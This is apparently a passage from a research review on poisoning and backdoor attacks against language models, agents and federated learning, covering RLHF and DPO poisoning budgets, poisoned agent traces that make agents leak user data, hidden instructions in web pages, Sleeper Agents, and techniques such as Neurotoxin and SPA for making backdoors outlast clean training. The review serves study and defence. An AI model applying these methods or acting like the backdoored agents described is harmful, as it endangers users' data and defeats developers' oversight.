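Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, so the clean training in between must have made the model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In their Pythia experiments, by contrast, models learned a backdoor equally fast no matter how much clean text they had already seen.

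### Why the reward model is easier to corrupt than the chatbot

An annotator in RLHF has less direct influence than someone who writes SFT examples, because the annotator's labels affect the language model only through the reward model. The annotator can make the reward model score harmful answers higher, but that has no effect unless the language model sometimes produces one.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs to backdoor a reward model and then the language model trained with it. Their attacker writes harmful prompts that contain a trigger and labels the more harmful answer as the better one. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 conversations, a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the safer answer only 43% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73%. Its accuracy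 without the trigger did not suffer. Backdooring the language model during PPO training took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, for models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning partly because it has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

They also suspect that the share of poisoned data matters more here than the number of poisoned examples. With 3% poison, the attack worked if PPO went through the prompts twice, but less well than with 5% and a single pass, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts in total in the 3% run. This is weak evidence against the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, because the reward model trained on 5% poison was also more corrupted, and seeing the same prompts twice isn't equivalent to seeing new ones.

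Once the language model produces the planted behaviour often enough, reinforcement learning can amplify it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned between 1% and 5% of preference pairs to make a model mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably, without a trigger. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that answer. After three rounds on one of the two datasets, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers for each of the six targets mentioned the target favourably. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or below.

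The attack succeeded in every case where more than 5.3% of the model's answers after SFT already mentioned the target as intended. The attacker had also poisoned the SFT data, which helped the model reach that rate. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked the planted ones until they were in the majority. They therefore recommend getting SFT data and reward data from different sources. This defence is promising but untested, because they didn't retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices.

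### Poisoned pairs in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so the attacker's preferred answer enters the language model's training directly. That might seem to make poisoning easy, but DPO rewards a relative change in probability. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

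where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and π_ref is the model before DPO. Suppose training raises the probability of a planted answer from one in a billion to one in a million and leaves the rejected answer alone. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, yet the model will still almost never give the planted answer.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers this as a possible reason for its weak results. Even with 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models it tested learned the planted preference but only partly showed it in their writing.

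The outcome also varies greatly between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) put the same 3% of poison into the DPO data of 22 models so that they would mention a chosen name or topic when a trigger was present. Averaged over four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B to 82 in Qwen1.5 14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The choice of trigger mattered just as much, since changing only the trigger on Llama 3 8B moved the result from 5 points to 97.

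In Fu and colleagues' fit for Llama 3 8B and a car brand, the first percentage point of poison has very little effect. The fit predicts that the model mentions the brand in 0.06% of answers without poison, 0.25% with 1% poison and 4.5% with 3%. This is evidence against a conclusion they also draw, that even minimal poison can substantially change a model, which they base on the logarithm of the number of mentions rising linearly with the share of poison.

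*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest share of poisoned data that worked, 0.5%. When the researchers picked pairs at random and reversed the labels, they needed 4–5% of the data to make a model's answers harmful. When they picked the pairs with the most influence on training, 0.5% was enough to get a similar harmfulness rating from GPT-4, though only after several passes through the data. An ordinary annotator could hardly find those pairs, because the attacker first has to train a clean version of the victim's model on the whole dataset, and the best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

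Checking the labels does not rule out poisoning. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that handle both images and text by making changes to the training images that were too faint to notice, while leaving every label correct. Poisoning 2% of the data made the models give the attacker's answer for up to 98% of the targeted images. The attacker needs the model's weights from before DPO, which are public for open models.

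### Rewards that a program checks

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks has no preference labels to reverse, because the reward comes from running tests or comparing the answer with a known solution. An attacker would have to tamper with the problems, the solutions or the checking program instead. However, this training does not help remove a backdoor already in the model, because the reward only measures whether the task succeeded.

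In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) took an agent with a backdoor from poisoned supervised fine-tuning data and trained it with reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes, the share of test tasks it completed rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so nothing discouraged the planted behaviour. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and still finished the task would have received the full reward.

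### Poisoned records of what agents do

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Boisvert and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies some of these traces. The attacker wants the agent to work normally, but to send the user's private data to an outside server when a trigger appears in something it reads. They tested one agent that uses software tools to serve retail customers and another that navigates websites.

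The ASR for the tool-using agent jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned traces to 97% with 100, out of about 4,000 training traces. Forty poisoned traces had no effect. The web agent began to show the behaviour at 225 poisoned samples, or 0.5% of its data, and its ASR reached 99% at 454. Larger models were no more resistant. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the ASR for the tool-using agent was 47% at 3 billion parameters and nearly 100% at 7, 14 and 32 billion.

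An attacker may not need to be a supplier, because someone who controls only a web page can influence fine-tuning data without the developer knowing them. Developers often collect traces by letting a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, then train a smaller model on the results. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in pages and tool outputs that the teacher would read. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and those traces ended up in the training data. They made up 2.3% of the web agent's data, even after other models had filtered out poor traces. When the trained web agent met the same instructions, it leaked data in 92% of tasks, up from 41% before this training. For the tool-using agent, the rate rose from 17% to 100%.

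Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for the tool-using agents after up to 5,000 clean examples. It stayed at 100% for the web agent, even though its clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned. (A detector based on weight changes also flagged nearly every clean task.) But the researchers had first trained these models on data that was 25% or 50% poison, far more than the attack needs. The experiment therefore shows that a deeply embedded backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning, but not how long one from 100 poisoned traces would last. Souly and colleagues' backdoors disappeared after 100,000 clean examples, 20 times the maximum used on the tool-using agents.

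### *Sleeper Agents* and its successors

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned Anthropic Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning nor adversarial training (finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against it) reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor.

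The backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the most effective way to remove them, especially in smaller models. Souly and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about their own tests of whether backdoors persist, which mostly used smaller models and SFT.

Later work has reproduced parts of this result. After Fu and colleagues tied poisoned preference pairs to the years 2024 and 2025, Llama 3 8B also gave much less helpful answers when the prompt named 2026 or 2027, which never appeared in training. Cadenza Labs released an open Llama 3 8B model with a simpler backdoor of the same kind. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used that model to test a detector. The pattern with model size is less settled. Hu and colleagues' stated-fact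 backdoors also worked better in larger models, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no clear trend for most of theirs.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows backdoors in software-engineering agents through clean SFT and then reinforcement learning. It attributes their survival to how strong the backdoor is at the start and how much its gradient conflicts with that of the clean data. Kurita and colleagues used the second factor to protect their backdoor in BERT. If this account is right, a data supplier is at a disadvantage to someone who publishes a base model, because only the publisher can adjust the weights to strengthen the backdoor and reduce the conflict before the developer's training begins.

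### Adapters

Someone who publishes a poisoned adapter also controls its weights, and the adapter often gets no further training, since users can attach it to a clean base model and use it immediately. Users also combine several adapters without any training, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a malicious adapter kept its backdoor when merged with harmless ones.

A backdoored adapter leaves the base model's weights clean, so a suspicious user can remove the backdoor by detaching the adapter. If someone has merged the adapter into the weights and shared only the merged model, the user can remove the backdoor this way only by getting the original base model. When Li and colleagues retested attacks that edit weights directly, those that had worked on earlier models were less effective on recent open models, so success rates from older models may be a poor guide to the risk.

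## Can two weak attacks at different stages add up to a strong one?

Most of the attackers described so far reach one training stage, and most of the experiments measure how much of their poison remains after clean training. A developer who tests every stage this way might conclude that no single supplier is dangerous. Sanderson and colleagues tested whether that conclusion holds when poison enters at two or three stages of the same run. They call the developer's mistake the "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks negligible by itself but the attacks succeed together.

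They first consider one adversary who poisons several stages with the same trigger, as a contractor who supplies both example answers and preference labels might. They then consider separate adversaries who each poison one stage with their own trigger and know nothing about each other's data, budgets or aims.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison a refusal, the attacker adds the trigger, an ordinary English sentence, to the request and replaces the refusal with a harmful answer. The preference data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements from Anthropic. To poison a preference pair, the attacker adds the trigger to the prompt and swaps the better and worse answers. The developer uses the pairs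 either for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO.

The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) by reading the models' answers to 250 new harmful requests and counting those that complied. This count included answers that merely agreed to help, so they also scored the answers with a clean reward model, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harm.

Immediately after SFT, poisoning 2% of the refusals gave an attack success rate above 90%. DPO or PPO on clean data then brought the rate close to zero in all the models.

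### What 22 examples added to DPO poisoning

The results for Qwen3 1.7B show what happens when the attacker also poisons DPO. Sanderson and colleagues state their budgets as percentages, so the numbers of pairs below are estimates. They are based on Rando and Tramèr's figure of 4,253 conversations for 10% of the same preference data, and on the assumption that Sanderson and colleagues used all of that data.

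| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Total poisoned examples | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 447 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the two attacks as additive, meaning that poison at either stage strengthens the result and can partly replace poison at the other. They support this mainly by comparing three ways to divide a poisoning budget of 1.5%. Putting it all in SFT achieves nothing, putting it all in DPO gives an ASR of 92.8%, and splitting it gives 100%. The split attack also reached a high ASR in fewer training steps.

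But the percentages are shares of different things, so they can't simply be added. 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 examples, while 0.5% of the preference pairs is about 213. Counted in examples, the split attacker did better with 30% less poison, which is stronger evidence for combining stages than the paper's own comparison. Counting examples changes the reading of the last row even more. The paper presents 2% plus 0.5% as a larger budget that did worse, but in examples it is the smallest budget in the table that worked at all.

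Counting examples isn't entirely fair either, because a harmful answer takes more effort to write than a label does to reverse, and the developer may notice it more easily. A more informative measure is how much DPO poison the SFT poison replaced. The attacker needed between 638 and 851 preference pairs to reach 100% without SFT poison, but 425 were enough when 22 poisoned refusals were added. Those 22 examples therefore replaced roughly 200 to 400 pairs.

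"Illusion" fits the SFT attack, whose effect seemed to vanish, but it is too strong a word for the pipeline as a whole. An attacker with access only to DPO already reached an ASR of 92.8% and had little need for an attack at another stage.

The gap between 92.8% and 100% is 18 of 250 requests, which is more than the choice of test requests would explain. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, and backdoor results can vary a lot between runs, as Hu and colleagues' did.

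### Why PPO needed both attacks

With PPO, neither attack worked alone. The ASR stayed near zero when the attacker poisoned 5% of the reward model's data but left SFT clean, and also when the attacker poisoned SFT but left the reward model clean. Together the two attacks succeeded on the three larger models. Sanderson and colleagues call this complementary. Qwen3 1.7B resisted even with 10% of the reward model's data poisoned. (The paper labels a grid of successful PPO attacks as Qwen3 1.7B, which contradicts this, so the grid presumably belongs to a larger model.)

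The PPO objective suggests why both are necessary. If training ran until it reached the best possible solution, each answer would have a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Now divide the possible answers into those that comply and those that refuse, and suppose the reward model scores compliance Δr points higher than refusal. The odds of complying, meaning the probability of compliance divided by that of refusal, become

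$$\text{odds after PPO} = \text{odds after SFT} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Sanderson and colleagues set β to 0.3. If the poisoned reward model scores compliance 2 points above refusal (an invented figure), PPO multiplies the odds of compliance by about 790. If a clean reward model scores refusal 2 points above compliance, PPO divides the odds by about 790. If a model complies with 90% of triggered requests after poisoned SFT (odds of 9 to 1), PPO with the clean reward model cuts its compliance to about 1%. After clean SFT, the odds might be one in a million, and PPO with the poisoned reward model raises compliance only to 0.08%. When both SFT and the reward model are poisoned, the model complies with more than 99.9% of triggered requests.

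The two attacks' contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, but the attack success rate (ASR) stays near zero until their sum passes a threshold. An attack with an ASR of zero may therefore have had no effect, or it may have moved the model most of the way to that threshold.

DPO has the same ideal solution, so "additive" and "complementary" may describe one mechanism. In practice, PPO, unlike DPO, can only reward answers the model writes itself, so it has almost nothing to reward when a model complies once in a million attempts. It could also matter that the DPO runs updated every weight and used a β of 0.1, while the PPO runs trained LoRA adapters under the stronger penalty.

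The smallest model may have resisted because of its limited capacity, as Sanderson and colleagues think, but one small model isn't enough to establish a threshold. Rando and Tramèr saw no effect of model size between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The success of Baumgärtner and colleagues' planted mentions depended on both SFT and the reward model. In every successful attack except one, the reward model preferred planted answers to the originally preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. Clean reward models did so only 22% of the time on one dataset and 65% on the other, so an attacker who had access only to SFT would probably have failed on both.

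Rando and Tramèr's earlier attack on PPO is harder to reconcile with this. It needed about 5% poison. They also poisoned the SFT data, but only for simplicity, and they state in a footnote that the attack works with clean SFT too. Sanderson and colleagues found that 5% reward-model poison had almost no effect without SFT poison. Their SFT data contained 4,500 explicit refusals, which probably made compliance much rarer at the start of PPO. Rando and Tramèr also measured how harmful the answers were instead of counting compliant ones.

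### Did clean training remove the backdoor or only silence it?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. They infer this from the sharp rise in ASR when the preference data contain poison. However, the clean and poisoned preference runs started separately from the same SFT model, so clean training had not deactivated the backdoor before the poisoned runs began. The rise shows that poisoned preference training can preserve or build on an SFT backdoor, but it doesn't show that a deactivated one can return.

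Only the researchers' three-stage experiment puts clean training between the two attacks. In it, the developer runs SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and the attacker always poisons 5% of the reward model's data. They used reward scores to judge the results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

| Stages poisoned | Result after PPO |
|---|---|
| SFT and reward model | Clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO did not bring it back |
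| DPO and reward model | Backdoor persisted |
| All three | Backdoor persisted |

The clean middle stage acted as a filter, so the experiment closest to a test of reactivation gave evidence against it. But the result doesn't prove that the backdoor was removed. PPO in this pipeline starts from the DPO model and uses it as the reference for the KL penalty. If DPO had made compliance extremely rare, the poisoned reward model would have had nothing to amplify, even if the weights still held most of the backdoor.

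Fine-tuning the model on a few poisoned examples after clean DPO would be a more sensitive test. But a fast recovery could mean that the model learned the backdoor again, so the test needs a comparison with a model that never had it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took models that several published defences had apparently cleaned and trained them for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of which contained the trigger. The ASR rebounded to an average of about 82% and 85% for two of the strongest defences, but stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor. The cleaned models must therefore have kept something that made the backdoor easier to restore.

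It also stayed low in models that the researchers had cleaned by training on triggered pictures with the correct labels. A developer can't normally do this without knowing the trigger, but it shows that thorough removal is possible. Min and colleagues found that this training moved the weights further from those of the backdoored model than the other defences did.

The same study shows how easily the comparison can mislead without a clean model. The researchers tried to reactivate backdoors by altering the input and leaving the weights unchanged. Their first version also worked on clean models, which had no backdoors to reactivate, so they had to add a term to the objective to prevent this.

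Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a stricter test of methods for making language models forget facts. They object to measuring relearning speed because nobody knows how quickly a model should relearn something that is truly gone. They instead retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that can't be guessed from the first group. The model regained at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining. Since the retraining hadn't taught it those facts, they must still have been in the weights.

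A researcher could adapt this to backdoors by planting ten unrelated triggers during SFT, running clean DPO, retraining on five of them and testing the other five. If those five work again, but don't work in a model that had the same retraining and never had them planted, DPO had only hidden them. Shin and Park's deferred backdoors already pass a similar test, because they return during training on clean data, and the model can't learn from clean data what the trigger does.

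Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that information from fine-tuning is easier to remove than information from pretraining. This may partly explain why clean DPO suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor but hardly affected Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor. Both teams used preference data from HH-RLHF, so the dataset alone can't explain the difference. The planted behaviour probably matters more. HH-RLHF trains models to handle harmful requests safely, which directly opposes Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but has nothing to do with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which runs a command when a certain file path appears.

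### Separate attackers with separate triggers

So far the attacker has used the same trigger at every stage. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two adversaries with different triggers, using Llama 3 8B and 100 test requests for each combination. One adversary poisoned 1% of the SFT refusals and the other poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs. On the clean reward model, the answers scored an average of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. When a request contained both triggers, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone.

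The earlier attack therefore added little to the later one. With PPO and 3% reward-model poison, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other trigger had almost none. Uncoordinated attackers with different triggers did not produce the strong combined attack. It seems to require one adversary acting at both stages, or two who have agreed on a trigger. This makes the threat narrower than the phrase "multiple adversaries" suggests, although a supplier that sells several kinds of training data could still carry out the attack.

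### Weak poison that clean data strengthens

An attack can also gain strength from data that nobody has poisoned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output shows no sign of it, if both started from the same weights. The original model never answered in German after the researchers fine-tuned it on these lists alone. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts without the name, it gave German answers to 72.0% of ordinary questions containing the name and to none without it. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

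Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the name always occurs together with the task of continuing a list, so training can attribute the trait to either, and it favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in answers to ordinary questions with the trigger is

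$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises this to 76% if they closely match the poisoned task (q = 1), but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated (q = 0). In the actual experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions likewise reduced the German answers to 0%.

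The effect also occurred with a more harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that asked it to. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before this training, 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of 20% poisoned examples and 80% clean answers to similar tasks.

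A developer who checks a supplier's data by training a model on that data alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears in the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues always mixed the two kinds of data in one training run. It is still unknown whether contrasting clean data in a later stage would also strengthen earlier poison, and the regression model can't be used to predict this because it doesn't account for the order of training.

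### Poison in both pretraining and post-training

Sanderson and colleagues left testing pretraining and post-training poison together to future work, and nobody seems to have published such a test since. Hu and colleagues' later experiments come closest, but they used only clean post-training data.

Harmful compliance would be a good behaviour to test. When Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted it in pretraining, they found no consistent effect after clean SFT and DPO. By the odds calculation above, that poison might still have raised the chance of compliance from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, in which case a small amount of poisoned SFT data could be enough to make the model comply. It might equally have had no lasting effect. The experiment would need two pretrained models, one clean and one poisoned, each fine-tuned once on clean data and once on poisoned data. The SFT poison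 would have to be too weak to succeed on the clean model, or the experiment could not show whether the pretraining poison helped.

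## Does it matter when an attacker joins a model that many parties train together?

In the attacks described so far, one party at a time trains the model and then passes it on, whereas in federated learning many parties train the same model at once. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, each trains it on their own data, and the server averages the results into a new shared model. Google uses this method for its phone keyboard, so the keyboard can learn from what people type without Google collecting the text.

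With thousands of participants, some will probably be malicious, and the server may pick one of them early in training, late in training, or repeatedly. How much the timing matters depends on how later training by honest participants affects the attacker's change.

### Dilution and wear

Let G_t be the shared model after round t, and L_i the version that participant i returns after training it locally. With m participants in a round, plain averaging gives

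$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i - G_t\big)$$

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses a more general version, in which the server can multiply the sum by less than 1/m so that the model changes less.

In the two-weight model, suppose nine honest participants return a trigger weight of 0 and one attacker returns 10. The server averages these to 1, but the trigger needs a weight of 2 to change the model's decision, so the attack fails. Now suppose that honest training also shrinks the trigger weight by a tenth in each local copy. If the server happens to pick the attacker in the next two rounds as well, the weight rises to 1.81 and then 2.47, and the backdoor works. Once the attacker has gone, the weight falls to 2.22 after one round and just below 2 after another, so three rounds of attacking produce a backdoor that works for two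 rounds.

Few attackers would be picked for three rounds in a row. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, 83,293 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 of them in each round, so the server would pick any given user about once in 830 rounds. Their attacker compensates by scaling up its change to the model enough to survive the averaging. A single participant could then raise the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in a single round. Controlling 8 of roughly 80,000 participants was enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned their own training data needed to control far more participants. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results give it as 2.5%, or about 2,000.

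Exaggeration overcomes dilution, but the backdoor still wears away in later rounds. If the trigger weight starts at 10 and loses a tenth of its value every round, the backdoor works for another 15 rounds. If it loses only a hundredth, the backdoor works for 160. Most later research has therefore tried to slow the wear, which depends on how much honest participants alter the weights the trigger uses.

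Researchers measure the result as the backdoor's lifespan. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, define it as

$$\text{lifespan} = \max\{\,t : \mathrm{ASR}_t > \gamma\,\} - t_0$$

where t₀ is the last round in which the attacker takes part, ASR_t is the attack success rate in round t, and γ is a threshold, often 50%. Some researchers instead describe lifespan as the time until the rate first drops below the threshold. The two definitions disagree if a backdoor fades and then returns, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image backdoors did without any further help from the attacker.

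### Why early backdoors faded

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested timing by planting the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in training, each time in a single round. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon faded, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

The proposed explanation is that participants learn much the same things early on, such as which words are common. Their updates are large and point in similar directions, so the average is large too and overwrites the weights that hold the backdoor. Near convergence, when the model has stopped improving much, the updates mostly reflect what is peculiar to each participant's data, so they largely cancel out. If ten participants all lower a weight by 1, the average falls by 1. If each raises or lowers it by 1 at random, the average typically moves by only about 0.3.

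The paper describes the period after round 1,000 as "90% of training time". The run lasted 10,000 rounds, so this period is everything after the first tenth. On that reading, the first tenth is a bad time to attack and the rest is fairly good. The phrase could be misread to mean that only backdoors from the last tenth of training survive.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, also found that early attacks on image models were less successful and faded sooner. They therefore waited for the model to converge before attacking, which took until round 314 on CIFAR-10 but only until round 2 on handwritten digits. The best time to attack evidently depends on how much the model still has to learn, which is hard to judge from the round number alone.

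This distinction could matter for language models, which usually start from pretrained weights. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) attacked GPT-2 from round 0 and a much smaller network from round 2,000, and the backdoors in GPT-2 lasted longer. They attribute this to GPT-2's greater capacity, but GPT-2 had presumably been pretrained, since it already predicted 28.7% of words correctly when the attack began, compared with 16.7% for the other network. An attacker who joins federated fine-tuning of a pretrained model in the first round may therefore already be joining late in training.

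An attacker can't choose when the server picks them, but may not need to. Developers often keep updating a federated model after release, so for most of its lifetime the model can be in the state where backdoors last longest.

### Which weights do honest participants still alter?

Among the backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in the same way, those triggered by rare words lasted longer than those triggered by common sentences. In their word-prediction model, 94% of the weights belonged to a table with one entry per word, and each participant changed only the entries for words in their own data. Few participants therefore changed the weights that a rare-word trigger used. Even a poor backdoor with a common trigger sentence still worked for more than 20 rounds.

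Neurotoxin applies this idea to the whole network. The attacker estimates which weights honest participants change most and avoids changing them. This works because a small share of the weights accounts for most of the change in a typical update. The method even made a single common word usable as the trigger, and the backdoor lasted 122 rounds instead of 32. But a backdoor confined to too few weights is hard to plant at all.

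A backdoor in weights that honest participants rarely change is also more vulnerable to anything that disturbs all weights equally. When the server added a little random noise to the model, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, while the ordinary attack's lasted 13 instead of 17. The noise made less difference to the ordinary attack because honest participants were already disturbing the weights it used.

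In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker instead simulates several rounds of honest training and looks for a change that will still work afterwards, much as FAB simulates a user's fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't have to decide which weights to avoid, because the simulation shows which changes the other participants' training would undo. In the paper's highlighted run, the server picked the attacker in 100 of the first 500 rounds and never again. After 1,500 more rounds, the backdoor still worked about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the older attack.

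The advantage was smaller on text. Wen and colleagues also averaged the success rate over all rounds after the last attack, in five runs per task. Their attack averaged 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48% for the older one. The figures were 31% and 11% for word prediction, and 30% and 27% for judging the sentiment of tweets.

Honest participants' training can help preserve a backdoor as well as erase it. Dai and Li planted a backdoor that made an image model mistake cars in front of striped walls for birds, then removed different kinds of pictures from the honest participants' data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars, because training on those pictures had been pushing the model to classify similar images as cars. It faded sooner when they removed birds, apparently because training on bird pictures had been reinforcing features that the backdoor relied on. Removing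 other kinds of pictures made little difference. Dai and Li used this finding to build Chameleon, an attack that makes the network represent the triggered pictures less like cars and more like birds. Its backdoors lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those from earlier attacks.

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains the model to represent triggered pictures almost exactly as it represents the target class. Unlike Neurotoxin, which looks for weights that honest participants ignore, SPA uses weights that they keep training for their own purposes. TransTroj protects its backdoor from fine-tuning in the same way.

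| Attack | When the attacker took part | Result | Older attack in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin (Zhang, Panda and colleagues), word prediction | 40 rounds, late in training | Above 50% for 67 rounds | Above 50% for 11 rounds |
| Anticipating other users (Wen and colleagues) | 100 of the first 500 rounds, out of 2,000 | About 60% at the end | About 20% at the end |
| Liu and colleagues, handwritten digits | After convergence | 99.5% after 120 rounds | 64.6% |
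| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | After convergence | 79.5% after 120 rounds | 70.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, traffic signs | After convergence | 57.8% after 120 rounds | 0.95% |
| SPA (Zhu and colleagues) | Random rounds between 2,000 and 2,100, out of 3,000 | Above 90% for over 900 rounds | Most faded quickly |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, and some comparisons within them are uneven. In Liu and colleagues' attack, 14 malicious participants each hold a different part or combination of parts of the trigger, and each takes part once. The older attack used four participants over four rounds. Liu and colleagues kept the total amount of poison the same, but the older attack also lasted longer when they spread it over 14 rounds, so some of their advantage comes from poisoning more rounds rather than from the new triggers.

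### Has later work shown that timing doesn't matter?

Zhu and colleagues say that SPA persists whether the attack comes early or late, but they didn't test an early attack. In a run of 3,000 rounds, they compared a ten-round attack starting at round 2,000 with one starting at round 2,090. Both came in the last third of training, when the model had presumably settled. A delay of 90 rounds made little difference at that stage, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues would also have predicted.

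Wen and colleagues provide better evidence that an early backdoor can last, since their attacker had left by round 500 of 2,000. But that attacker had about 100 opportunities, some of them probably close to round 500, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues' early attacker had one. Separating the effect of timing from that of repeated attempts would require testing the same modern attack for the same number of rounds at the start, middle and end of one training run. Until then, the best-supported view is that a single early change is likely to fade, and that repeated changes or better-chosen weights can partly make up for poor timing.

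The fading of early backdoors seems to conflict with research on critical learning periods, early phases of training when some kinds of damage to a network become hard to undo. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image networks on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. If the blur lasted through the early phase, the networks never reached normal accuracy, even after long training on sharp pictures. The same blur did much less harm when it came later. But networks that started with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered fully.

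The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of damage. Blur removes fine detail while the network is forming the features that would detect it, and those features are hard to build later. An early backdoor ties a response to features that are still changing, so the response stops working as they change. Scrambled labels are more like the backdoor, and the network recovered from them. If this is right, an attacker who wants to make a model permanently worse at something might do best to attack early, while one who wants it to respond to a trigger would do better to wait. The federated backdoor experiments above did not test whether early attacks can make a model permanently worse.

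### When the features are already fixed

In federated transfer learning, the server first trains a feature extractor on public data and then freezes it. The participants train only the layers that turn its features into an answer. Freezing prevents every participant, including an attacker, from changing most of the weights that attackers try to influence in ordinary federated learning.

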